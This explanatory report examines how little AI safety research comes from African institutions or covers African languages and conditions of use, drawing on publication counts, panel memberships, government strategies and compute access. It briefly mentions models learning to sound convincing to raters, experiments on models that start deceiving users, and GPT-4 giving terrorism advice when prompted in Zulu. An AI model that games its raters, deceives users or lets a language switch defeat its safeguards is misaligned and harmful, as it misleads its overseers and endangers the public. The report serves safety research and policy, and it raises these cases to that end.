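# What AI safety research loses when African researchers and contexts are largely absent

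## AI safety research and the African institutions in it

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or wider effects on society. Technical researchers test what a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) can do, study why it behaves as it does, and look for ways to change that behaviour. Others study policy questions, such as who should test a model before its public release. Most of the people and money in the field are in North America, Europe and a few Asian countries. African institutions produce little of this research, although people across the continent use many of the same models as people elsewhere, often in languages and circumstances that the testers did not have in mind.

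Alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. This is hard because developers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line, but train the model on an enormous body of text and then reward the answers that human raters, or other models, prefer. The model may learn what the developers wanted, or something that only resembles it, such as how to sound convincing to a rater. Alignment researchers try to detect the difference, for instance by giving a model chances to cheat with no apparent risk of discovery, or by examining its internal computations. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) treat alignment as a technical subfield distinct from AI security, which for them mainly means protecting models, data and infrastructure against interference such as theft.

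### From a safety test to a release decision

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. If a developer worries that a new model could help criminals defraud people by phone, testers begin with a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen. In this case, the criminal picks targets, writes a plausible message in the name of a bank, keeps the conversation going and gets the victim to hand over a code. The testers turn those steps into tasks and run the model on them many times. They also vary the instructions and give the model extra tools, because a model that fails at first may succeed with better prompting. Evaluators call this capability elicitation. People then grade the results, or an LLM judge (a language model) does so in their place.

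The testers compare the scores with a threshold, ideally one they fixed in advance. If the model is too good at fraud, the developer can train it to refuse such requests, add a guardrail model (a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe), restrict who gets access, or delay the release. The testers should run the tests again after any such change. The developer usually makes the final decision, under a safety policy it wrote itself. Government testers sometimes see the model before release, but their findings are seldom binding.

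*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) relays advice from France's evaluation institute that evaluators with little time or money should first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The advice is sensible, but it also shows how a harm can escape notice. If nobody includes a particular kind of fraud in the threat model, there will be no task to test for it, and no score or threshold that could delay a release. Testers working in English will likewise miss a failure that appears only in Hausa.

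### Narrow and broad meanings of "AI safety"

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) point out in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that AI safety has no universal definition. Some authors limit it to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and often to catastrophes such as biological attacks or the loss of human control. Others include harms from systems already in use. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) takes the wider view that the field covers biased algorithms and unreliable systems as well as threats to humanity's existence, and argues that the dominant discussion gives too much weight to abstract future threats.

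Authors sometimes define AI safety around a narrow set of systems but include a broad range of harms, which causes some confusion. Segun and colleagues define it by reference to frontier models, yet the harms they list range from technical to socioeconomic, environmental and existential. Their survey of African risks also includes police facial-recognition cameras in Uganda, which would not usually count as frontier models. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, an account of a 2025 webinar, similarly includes a definition that refers to highly advanced systems, then reports Scott Timcke's argument that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some".

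Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, sort by type of risk instead. "Proximate" safety deals with near-term and fairly tractable dangers from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural" safety deals with the concentration of power in a few states or firms, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. A national regulator can do something about proximate risks, but structural risks need international agreement. Iluobe and Selvan present the distinction as their own working device and stress that the two kinds of risk feed each other. For example, widespread disinformation weakens the oversight that might restrain a concentration of power.

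African authors do not all favour the broad meaning. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, came close to that position at a roundtable in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he argued that the real existential threats to Africa are the immediate ones, to democracy, social harmony and human agency, though some scientists should still study rogue AI. Wiaterek and colleagues, by contrast, warn African leaders that advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation or even human extinction. Darlington Akogo, an AI developer at the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI, has tested a frontier-style question, whether a model without safeguards would design toxic substances.

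What the field loses through African absence depends partly on whether AI safety is defined narrowly or broadly. Under the narrow definition, it loses researchers who might have contributed to the common problem, and its tests overlook how frontier models behave in African languages or when Africans use them. The broad definition adds harms such as a faulty university grading program, which makes the list of overlooked harms much longer. But it also counts much existing African work on surveillance, data protection and bias as safety research, so African participation looks larger. Using the narrow definition to count researchers and the broad one to count harms therefore overstates the problem.

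### Summits, institutes and the network

AI safety became a subject of regular diplomacy in November 2023, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and India (February 2026) followed. Segun and colleagues credit the Bletchley meeting with the creation of AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. These are public bodies whose technical staff test models and develop testing methods. Several have since changed "safety" to "security" in their names.

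The institutes formed an international network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. Kenya was still the only African member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026. One seat in ten is not much for a continent of 54 countries, but "exclusion", the word Wiaterek and colleagues use, is too strong because Kenya was a founding member.

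It is unclear whether Kenya has its own safety institute. Segun and colleagues reported in August 2025 that no African country had one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) refers to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute", but the Kenyan government does not appear to have announced such a body. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*, a September 2026 report on a planned international declaration, mentions the special envoy but no institute. The most likely explanation is that Kenya's seat belongs to another kind of government office, since the Mission Statement describes the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". Thigo, whom President William Ruto had appointed envoy in March 2024, spoke at the launch, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

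Kenya has done substantive work as a member of the network, which has published three joint testing exercises in which several members test the same models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes one that measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore and the United Kingdom led a 2025 exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools). Kenyan researchers built new tasks and tools for it on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, contributed to the cybersecurity analysis and co-authored the report. Adan and colleagues reviewed every member's documented role in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes also ran the models, while no document shows Kenya running one. They caution that the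 record does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. It does show that a country can supply part of a test's content without controlling the systems used to run it.

Rwanda also approved a national AI agency in June 2026, which *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026) presents as a general AI institution, not a safety institute. Eswatini came closer to having a safety institute on 27 October, when its standards authority and the organisation AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence. The centre plans to train auditors and regulators and to test AI systems against local conditions, but its laboratory is still a proposal, according to *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (allAfrica, 2026). The statement that no African state has a dedicated AI safety body was correct in 2025 but now needs qualification. Nobody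 has yet shown that an African government body runs its own tests on frontier models.

### African organisations

Outside government, a few African groups have worked on AI safety from the start, and others came to it from digital policy or language technology.

The ILINA Program, in Nairobi, runs seminars and fellowships for Africans starting careers in AI safety research, and employs junior scholars. AI Safety South Africa, which grew out of AI Safety Cape Town, trains local researchers and studies evaluation methods. Both were active by February 2025, when Okolo highlighted them, using the name AI Safety Cape Town for the second. The Equiano Institute is a small research group working on AI governance and safety in Africa. Joanna Wiaterek, who co-wrote both the African agenda and the study of evaluation infrastructure, listed the institute as her affiliation on the agenda.

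The newer African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened on 28 September 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). The University of Cape Town houses the hub, the Global Center on AI Governance co-leads it, and British and Canadian public money funds it, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The university lists at least six publications, training for 20 or more researchers from at least seven countries, and influence on policy in two or more countries. Those figures are all minimums, so they read like targets, and the operation would be modest even if it met them.

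The Global Center on AI Governance, based in South Africa, is a research organisation that emphasises human rights. Its main projects are the African Observatory on Responsible AI and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries. Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank, has studied telecommunications and digital policy since the early 2000s and now brings the same concerns, including access and inequality, to AI. Masakhane is a network of researchers across the continent, with no single headquarters, who have built datasets and translation tools for African languages since 2019. Few of its members would call that safety research, but testing a model in Igbo or Amharic requires such data.

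These organisations overlap a good deal. The African agenda alone has authors at the Global Center, Research ICT Africa, the University of Cape Town and the Equiano Institute, so there are fewer separate research teams than organisations.

### Three absences

People who say that Africa is missing from AI safety may mean that African researchers are missing, that African languages and data are missing, or that nobody has considered the conditions in which Africans use AI. The network's joint tests illustrate the shortage of researchers. Only one of the network's ten members is African, and other members lead the tests, so hardly anyone from the continent helps decide what counts as a harmful answer or how to score it. Safeguards can also fail in languages that safety work has left out. Wiaterek and colleagues cite GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which gave advice on committing terrorism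 when testers wrote to it in Zulu.

How people use AI systems in Africa is harder to see from outside the continent. At the 2026 roundtable, Okolo gave the example of automated grading systems that had caused problems for students at African universities. A test of the underlying model, even in the right language, might find nothing wrong, because the harm depends on how a university uses the marks and whether students can contest them. Okolo added that AI incident databases cover the continent poorly, and that a search for "Africa" brought up entries about African Americans.

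A study can involve African researchers, institutions or contexts without involving all three. Segun and colleagues describe their paper as the work of researchers and practitioners from Africa, but the author list includes people at Oxford, Cambridge and the University of Luxembourg. A count by institution would place those authors in Europe, but a count by origin would overlook the fact that a scholar who has lived abroad for years may have no recent experience of how a Kenyan clinic uses a chatbot. Akogo's experiment with toxic substances came from a researcher at an African company, but it concerned a danger that is much the same everywhere and did not depend on any African language.

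Teams based in Singapore and the United Kingdom, the United States or Spain led four of the 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that Adan and colleagues examined. Such a team can test a model well in Swahili, but people abroad still decide what to test and whether to test again when the next model comes out.

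## Counts of authors, publications and government activity

Africa has about 1.55 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 19%. One would expect its share of AI research to be smaller, because richer countries do more research in almost every field. Population is still a sensible basis for comparison, since AI systems can harm people in countries that do no AI research.

### Authors and papers

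The broadest recent count is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The report classified about 258,000 computer science publications from 2024 as AI research and sorted them by the location of the authors' institutions. Sub-Saharan Africa's share was 0.83%. The region has about 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, so its share of publications was about one-twentieth of its share of population.

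The compilers could not place 37% of the publications in any region, probably because of changes in the database they used. Excluding those publications raises the sub-Saharan share to 1.3% (0.83 ÷ 62.67), still only a twelfth of the region's share of population. For the region to reach 16% overall, about 40% of the unplaced papers would have to come from there, which is hard to believe. The survey also covers only English-language work. This excludes African papers in French, Portuguese and Arabic, but also papers in Chinese, so it could either raise or lower Africa's share.

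North African countries are grouped separately with the Middle East, and that group had 4.27% of publications. Even if all of its papers came from North Africa, the whole continent would have only 5.1%. This fits the estimate of less than 5% that *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) takes from earlier work. Iluobe and Selvan repeat a much lower figure from the *Financial Times*, less than 0.5%, but it refers to the production of machine learning and large language models, and a country can publish many papers without building any models.

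The leading conferences matter more for safety because much of the technical work appears there, but the evidence on them is thin. *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (Sallan, 2026) mapped the countries behind 504 papers at one of the main machine learning conferences and described Africa and South America as excluded from the AI race. It gives no African total, and its sample is about one-seventh the size of the 3,703 ICLR papers that *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) collected from the same year. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed every accepted paper at NeurIPS, an even larger conference. It singles out institutions in China, the United States, Abu Dhabi, Singapore and South Korea but none in Africa, and it gives no African share either.

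Conference attendance is a poor substitute for author counts. ICLR had 9,954 participants in 2026, and none of the eight countries with more than 200 was African, according to ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026). Brazil was one of the eight, with 377, but the conference was held in Rio de Janeiro that year.

The figure for computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, is firmer but older. *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa* (2023) reports that African authors had 0.2% of ten years of papers at CVPR, the field's main conference. That is about a hundredth of Africa's share of the world population, and it includes authors who had moved to institutions elsewhere. The researchers found 49 such people by looking for an African institution among each author's past affiliations, a method that misses anyone who left before publishing.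 Other regions are also far behind the leaders. *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa* (2024) attributes 74% of top-tier publications to North America and Asia, which leaves about a quarter for Europe and everyone else.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for AI safety research. The closest is from a study of research on AI bias. *Whose fairness?* (2026) describes Africa as substantially underrepresented among all authors and among first authors, who usually lead the work. Authors in the United States contributed to 389 of the papers, those in the United Kingdom to 79 and those in China to 60.

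A count like this measures an absence but not what the field loses by it. If African researchers would have asked the same questions and run the same tests as everyone else, the field has lost their labour and little more. *Whose fairness?* found a weak-to-moderate association, across 11 countries and five subject areas, between where authors work and what they study (Cramér's V was 0.23, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). More African authors would therefore plausibly bring different questions, but the study doesn't show which ones, or whether the answers would have changed any safety test.

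### Expert panels

Africa is much better represented on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which will report every year on research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years, on the Secretary-General's recommendation, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight members from African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. They make up 20% of the panel, slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population.

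The share is lower when members are counted by where they live. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, found only three based in Africa, or 7.5%. Others hold posts at Princeton, ETH Zurich and Dalhousie University in Canada. Kherroubi Garcia thinks this partly reflects Africa's "brain drain", but adds that people do not stop being Senegalese or Nigerian when they move.

Neither way of counting is quite right. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor at the University of Luxembourg but also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works in Kenya, but for Microsoft.

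Governments nominated the panel that advised on the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were three of the 30 countries represented, or 10%. In the table below, a ratio of 1 would mean Africa's share matched its share of the world's population.

| What was counted | Source | African share | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
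| AI publications in 2024, sub-Saharan Africa | Stanford HAI | 0.83% | 16% | 0.05 |
| The same, without publications of unknown origin | Stanford HAI | 1.3% | 16% | 0.08 |
| Ten years of CVPR papers, including African authors abroad | *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa* | 0.2% | 19% | 0.01 |
| UN panel, by nationality | United Nations | 20% | 19% | 1.1 |
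| UN panel, by place of work | Kherroubi Garcia | 7.5% | 19% | 0.4 |
| Countries on the safety report's panel | International AI Safety Report | 10% | 19% | 0.5 |

Africans are much better represented on the panels than in the publications because panel members were chosen with geography in mind. The UN panel has members from all five UN regions. Its membership shows that qualified Africans are available, but is little guide to how many there are.

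### Reviews of the safety literature

Literature reviews deal instead with the absence of African languages and people as subjects of research. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found a persistent and growing language gap, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026). The later paper criticises such reviews for grouping African languages into a general "low-resource" category, meaning languages with little digital text and few labelled datasets. A gap between English and all other languages does not show how Hausa compares with Bengali, for example.

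Lemofouet and colleagues searched three databases using terms for language models, safety and languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic by name. They found about 1,500 records, or 1,300 after removing duplicates. A program then discarded papers that were too old or had too few relevant keywords, which left 242. The researchers used Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, to screen those against the inclusion rules, which left 70, and then settled on 50.

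The researchers used a language model to screen papers, then checked its rejections and found nothing useful among them. The keyword filter removed far more papers, over 1,000. It would probably have excluded a study that described the same problem in other words, and a study written in French might never have been found.

The review's main finding for Africa is that its languages have fewer safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) than those of other multilingual regions. Not all of the 50 papers are about Africa. When Lemofouet and colleagues describe methods for making models safer, they name work on Hindi, Thai, Tibetan and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but none on an African language. Researchers have managed to do this work for several other languages with limited data, so the dominance of English does not fully explain the shortage.

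Silva and Oduro examined a much larger body of work, but only to see whether safety research deals with anti-Black racism. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). Of the 2,182 safety papers across all six years, eight mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

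The definitions probably produced some of that result. Each paper went into exactly one class. Ethics covered harms such as discrimination, while safety covered aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore nearly always count as ethics, leaving few mentions of race among the safety papers. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definitions are their main design decision. Another of their results depends less on this sorting. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three describe racial harm in safety terms. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers.

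This is weaker evidence about Africa than it may seem. The study counts what papers are about and does not record where authors work. It would count a paper about Black Americans as naming a Black community but might not count one about Kikuyu speakers. Abstracts also leave out groups that the full paper discusses. For African conditions of use, it matters more that 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics. Researchers who score a model's answers by computer will rarely discover what happens when a nurse in a rural clinic acts on them.

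### African work outside the counts

A good deal of African research never reaches the databases. Researchers presented 277 posters at the 2025 Deep Learning Indaba, an annual machine learning meeting for the continent, but its archived proceedings hold only 19 papers, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026). Those were the meeting's first full, peer-reviewed proceedings. Many of the other posters probably did not become papers, though some presumably were published elsewhere. The meeting covers machine learning in general, so only part of this work would bear on safety.

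Other work is in the databases but is credited partly to institutions outside Africa. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) surveys research on natural language processing (software that handles human language) for African languages. The University of Pretoria leads its list of institutions with 53 papers, followed by Carnegie Mellon University in the United States with 44 and Saarland University in Germany with 38. Nine institutions have at least 25 papers, and five of them are African, counting the Masakhane network. African languages can therefore receive attention without African institutions doing most of the research. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* adds that African researchers are much more likely to write papers with European or Asian institutions, where the funding comes from, than with colleagues in neighbouring countries.

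Joint papers make the publication shares harder to interpret. Stanford HAI gives one credit to each country on a paper, however many authors work there. Under that rule, Africa would get three credits for the review by Lemofouet and colleagues (Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa), and the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom would get one each. Cameroon would get only one of those seven credits, although four of the review's 12 authors, including the first, are at a single institute there. The rule can also overstate Africa's contribution when a large foreign team adds one African co-author.

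Practitioners have said that the people doing AI safety work in Africa could be counted on two hands. Others reply that there is more work than outsiders notice, and they are clearly right if safety is defined broadly. The African agenda by Segun and colleagues has 25 authors, at least 16 of whom gave South African or Ghanaian institutions as their affiliation. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues adds another six who list only African institutions, bringing the total for the two papers to at least 22.

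The lower number may be roughly right if AI safety is defined narrowly. The agenda is a policy paper, and most of its authors' organisations work on governance, rights or development. Few people at African institutions seem to study alignment or test frontier models for dangerous abilities, though nobody has done a proper census. A census would need a rule for borderline cases, such as someone who builds a hate-speech filter for Hausa and calls it language technology.

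### Government activity

The most commonly cited figure for African governments is that "only 26.8% of states measured" showed concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Segun and colleagues took it from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers assessed 138 countries in 19 areas. The index researchers found evidence of such activity in 11 of the 41 African countries they covered. If the 13 African countries left out of the index had done nothing, the continent-wide share would be 20%.

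The index counted a country among the 11 if there was evidence of any one of three things: government frameworks, government actions or initiatives by non-state actors. A country could therefore qualify because of a university or a charity. The evidence can also be slight. Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds, and part of its evidence is a passage in a digital masterplan calling for a future AI plan that would ensure safety. The share of governments doing something practical in 2024, when the index came out, was probably below 26.8%.

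The number may have risen since. Stanford HAI reports that more sub-Saharan countries were preparing AI strategies in 2025, though a strategy may contain little about safety. Africa also had the lowest average score of any region in this area of the index. The Global Center on AI Governance produced the index, and seven of the agenda's authors work there, so the agenda is not an independent check on the number.

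Iluobe and Selvan looked at fewer countries in more detail, rating the AI strategies of 13 countries (their introduction says twelve) and the African Union. They also sorted 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten countries and the Union issued between 2023 and 2026. All the strategies scored high for their emphasis on development, but scores for safety varied much more. Nigeria and Morocco scored high on safety, four countries medium-high, South Africa medium and the other six low.

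Seven of the 13 strategies scored medium or better for safety, a more favourable result than the paper's conclusion that African governments pay comparatively little attention to it would suggest. This is partly because the safety rating covered ethics, governance and risk management of all kinds. Most of the passages concerned near-term, "proximate" risks, and "structural" risks received little attention anywhere, so the conclusion is better supported for safety in the narrow sense.

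A government's AI strategy can differ from its leaders' public statements. Ethiopia scored medium-high for its strategy but low for its speeches and statements, while Nigeria scored high for the first and medium for the second. Iluobe and Selvan warn that governments often promise more in strategies than they can carry out, and that speeches depend on the occasion and the audience. They also note that most African countries have no AI strategy, so the 13 are among the most engaged. Iluobe and Selvan say that Africa is not alone in putting adoption first, but without similar ratings for countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, one cannot tell whether African governments are unusual.

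The coding is the weakest part of the study. Its two authors do not say whether both rated every document or how often they agreed. They reasonably decided against automated classification because the collection was too small and varied. But the line between "medium" and "medium-high" is a matter of judgement, and a second set of independent ratings for about 50 documents would not have been much work.

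Language may also have affected the results. Iluobe and Selvan left out some speeches and statements because of language and translation problems. Among the strategies, five of the six low scores went to countries that govern largely in French or Arabic: Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania and Senegal. The sixth, Zambia, uses English. Morocco is an exception to the pattern, with a high score. The difference in scores may well be real, but it could also arise if Iluobe and Selvan worked from translations or summaries. A coder fluent in French and Arabic could check this by rating the originals.

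## Surveys and inventories of compute, literature access and funding

African institutions publish little AI research of any kind, and explanations usually start with a shortage of computing power, or compute. Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and most African universities have few of them. Safety researchers also need to read other researchers' work, get to know some of them, and earn a living. The main obstacle depends a good deal on the kind of research.

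### The 5% figure

Papers and policy documents often repeat that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate compute. The figure comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) website. Alexander Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa, and Celina Lee co-founded Zindi, where data scientists compete to solve problems set by companies and governments.

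Tsado and Lee drew on an earlier analysis of 11,000 Zindi members, which found that 1% had GPUs at work. Another 4% could pay for cloud GPUs, typically with cloud credits or venture capital. Most of this group could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, which offers some free GPU time.

The post does not explain how the 11,000 were selected or when the data were collected. ITWeb puts Zindi's membership at over 80,000 people from more than 180 countries, so the sample may not be typical of Zindi's members. The figure also measures access rather than need. Someone who enters a contest to predict crop yields from a spreadsheet may never need a GPU but would still be counted in the 95%, as would someone who can manage with Colab.

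Later publications make the figure look better supported than it is. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conclusion to UNDP, working with Zindi and Alliance4ai. *Africa's AI moment* (Tsado and Miller, World Economic Forum, December 2025) applies it to "AI innovators" in general. Tsado also co-wrote the original post, so the article adds no independent evidence. Zindi also has an agreement with Cassava Technologies, a company that rents out GPUs. Few people who know African universities would be surprised if the figure were roughly right, but it comes from one unpublished analysis of one platform's members.

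Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) describe their methods much more fully in *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*. They surveyed institutions instead of individuals, received 118 submissions from 28 countries, and kept the 67 that were complete and consistent enough. Average readiness for scientific computing was 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The weakest areas included GPU access, ordinary processors, software and connectivity.

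The institutions rated themselves, and Korir and colleagues found them through mailing lists, professional networks and LinkedIn. Institutions with an interest in computing were probably more likely to reply, so the true average could well be lower. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. To stop one or two replies from deciding a country's score, the researchers added the equivalent of five average replies to each country. If a country had two real replies, its score therefore shows only two-sevenths of the difference between those replies and the continental average.

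The survey found that buying GPUs would not be enough. Institutions reported import restrictions, slow purchasing and a shortage of staff who can run a GPU cluster. Sometimes a grant expires before the purchase is complete. Connectivity was worse than the researchers expected, given how much research networks have invested in it. The researchers suspect that the problem lies mainly within and around the institutions.

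### Where the chips are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped the GPUs that anyone can rent from six large American and Chinese cloud companies. In October 2023 those companies had 101 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) with GPUs. Only one was in Africa, in South Africa, and the best chip it offered was the V100, from 2017. A later Oxford study covered nine companies and found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries. South Africa was still the only African country among them, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

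Both studies count regions rather than chips, and leave out universities and smaller local companies. The counts are also only a rough guide to what a safety researcher can use, because someone in Accra can rent a GPU in Virginia. Manouan and colleagues cite typical delays of 74 to 84 milliseconds when African users connect to two of the largest clouds, against 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. The longer delay could be a nuisance in a voice assistant but makes no difference to an experiment that runs overnight. Location matters more when a country's law requires data such as patient records to stay inside its borders.

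Paying for a cloud GPU can be harder than reaching one. Cloud companies generally want an internationally accepted bank card, and Manouan and colleagues report that only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Some debit cards also work, so the barrier is lower than that figure implies. Few cloud companies take mobile money, the usual way to pay in many African countries. They also mostly charge in dollars, so the same experiment costs more when the naira or the cedi falls.

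Africa also has up to 35 supercomputers in 11 countries, most of them built for work such as weather forecasting. Upgrades to Morocco's Toubkal added about 20 A100s (Nvidia's 2020 chip) and 12 newer H100s. Senegal's Taouey has 48 V100s, and a machine in Côte d'Ivoire has 24 even older chips. Manouan and colleagues point out that a single new Nvidia server has a far higher rated speed than most of these machines. This comparison exaggerates the gap because Nvidia rates its servers on the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, while supercomputers are normally rated on higher-precision arithmetic. The chips' age is still a handicap, because some of the software that makes language models run efficiently needs newer ones.

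### New capacity in 2025 and 2026

Cassava has the largest plans. Manouan and colleagues describe a $720 million project for up to 12,000 GPUs in countries including South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco. The Egyptian site opened in September 2026 and offers GPU time to government bodies and businesses, according to *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026). In November, Popa relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was in talks with American and Middle Eastern investors (*Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, 2026). Days later, Bannier reported that Cassava's data centres were filling faster than expected (*Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, 2026).

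In August, three other firms announced a South African AI cloud with more than 400 new Nvidia GPUs (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). A much larger 500-megawatt site is planned near Casablanca, according to *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026). Many of these chips are not in Africa yet. According to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the whole continent has fewer GPUs than are planned for a single campus in the United Arab Emirates.

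That comparison is a poor guide to what researchers need. Tsado and Miller estimate that African researchers and small companies have an unmet demand of 7 million GPU-hours for training models over three years. One GPU running continuously for three years provides about 26,000 hours, so about 270 GPUs would meet that demand. The South African project alone has more than that. Either the estimate is far too low, which is quite possible, or the number of chips on the continent will soon matter less than who can afford to use them. Tsado and Miller warn that new data centres could sit empty without affordable GPUs and organised demand.

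The African Compute Initiative plans an AI computing cluster for researchers. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) announced in March that the cluster should be running within 12 months. About 100 active users are expected in the first year and 300, at five or more institutions, by the end of the third. People with unreliable internet will be able to submit a job and collect the results later. UNDP is also setting up smaller GPU sites for startups and universities, according to its *Africa's AI Moment*.

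It is uncertain whether safety researchers will get much of this computing time. The University of Cape Town lists AI safety research among the initiative's purposes. But at the first workshop, in May 2026, participants described other kinds of projects held back by a lack of compute. Thwani's *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (2026) gives examples from language technology, health, and climate and weather forecasting, but none from safety. Participants also discussed several kinds of fairness in allocating time, such as equal waiting times or equal access for institutions, and noted that these can conflict.

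### What a safety experiment costs

Suppose a researcher in Nairobi wants to know whether three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) refuse harmful requests less often in Hausa, Swahili and Amharic than in English. She writes 500 requests, has them translated, and gives each model every request five times in each language. At an average of 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per answer, the 30,000 answers come to 15 million tokens. One A100 GPU can produce roughly 1,000 tokens a second with a small model when it handles many requests at once, so this takes about four hours. Failed runs and repeats might bring the total to 20 hours.

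Tsado and Lee's post gives two different prices for an hour on an A100. They first write that $1,000 a month buys two hours a day, or about $17 an hour. Later, $5,000 a month buys five hours a day, or about $33 an hour. The second price may be for a whole server, since large cloud companies often rent A100s in groups of eight. In that case, one chip costs about $4 an hour. The table uses the full range. The other prices are round numbers chosen for illustration.

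| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the answers | 20 GPU-hours at $4 to $33 | $80 to $670 |
| Grading by an LLM judge | 30 million tokens read at $3 per million, 1.5 million written at $15 per million | $110 |
| Translating the requests | 1,500 translations, 10 minutes each, at $5 an hour | $1,250 |
| Checking a tenth of the African-language answers | 2,250 answers, 3 minutes each, at $5 an hour | $560 |

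The computing would cost between $190 and $780. This is less than the monthly budget that Tsado and Lee report for people who pay for cloud GPUs, but those people are only 4% of their sample. Kenya's GDP per person is about $2,000 a year, so someone there paying out of her own pocket would spend between one and five months of average income. The cost would be higher if the models split African words into more tokens than English ones, as they usually do.

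Even so, most of the total goes to translators and checkers, and a cheaper GPU would not reduce that part. A team can save money by testing fewer models or languages, as the AfriGuard researchers did in their work on harmful requests, but its results will cover less.

Research that changes a large model takes far more compute than research that only tests one. An alignment researcher might train a model in ten slightly different ways to see which version starts to deceive its users. If each run takes eight GPUs for three days, the experiment needs 5,760 GPU-hours. Even at $4 per GPU-hour, that costs about $23,000, or nearly two years of a $1,000 monthly budget. Lack of compute therefore explains the shortage of African alignment research much better than it explains the shortage of safety tests in African languages.

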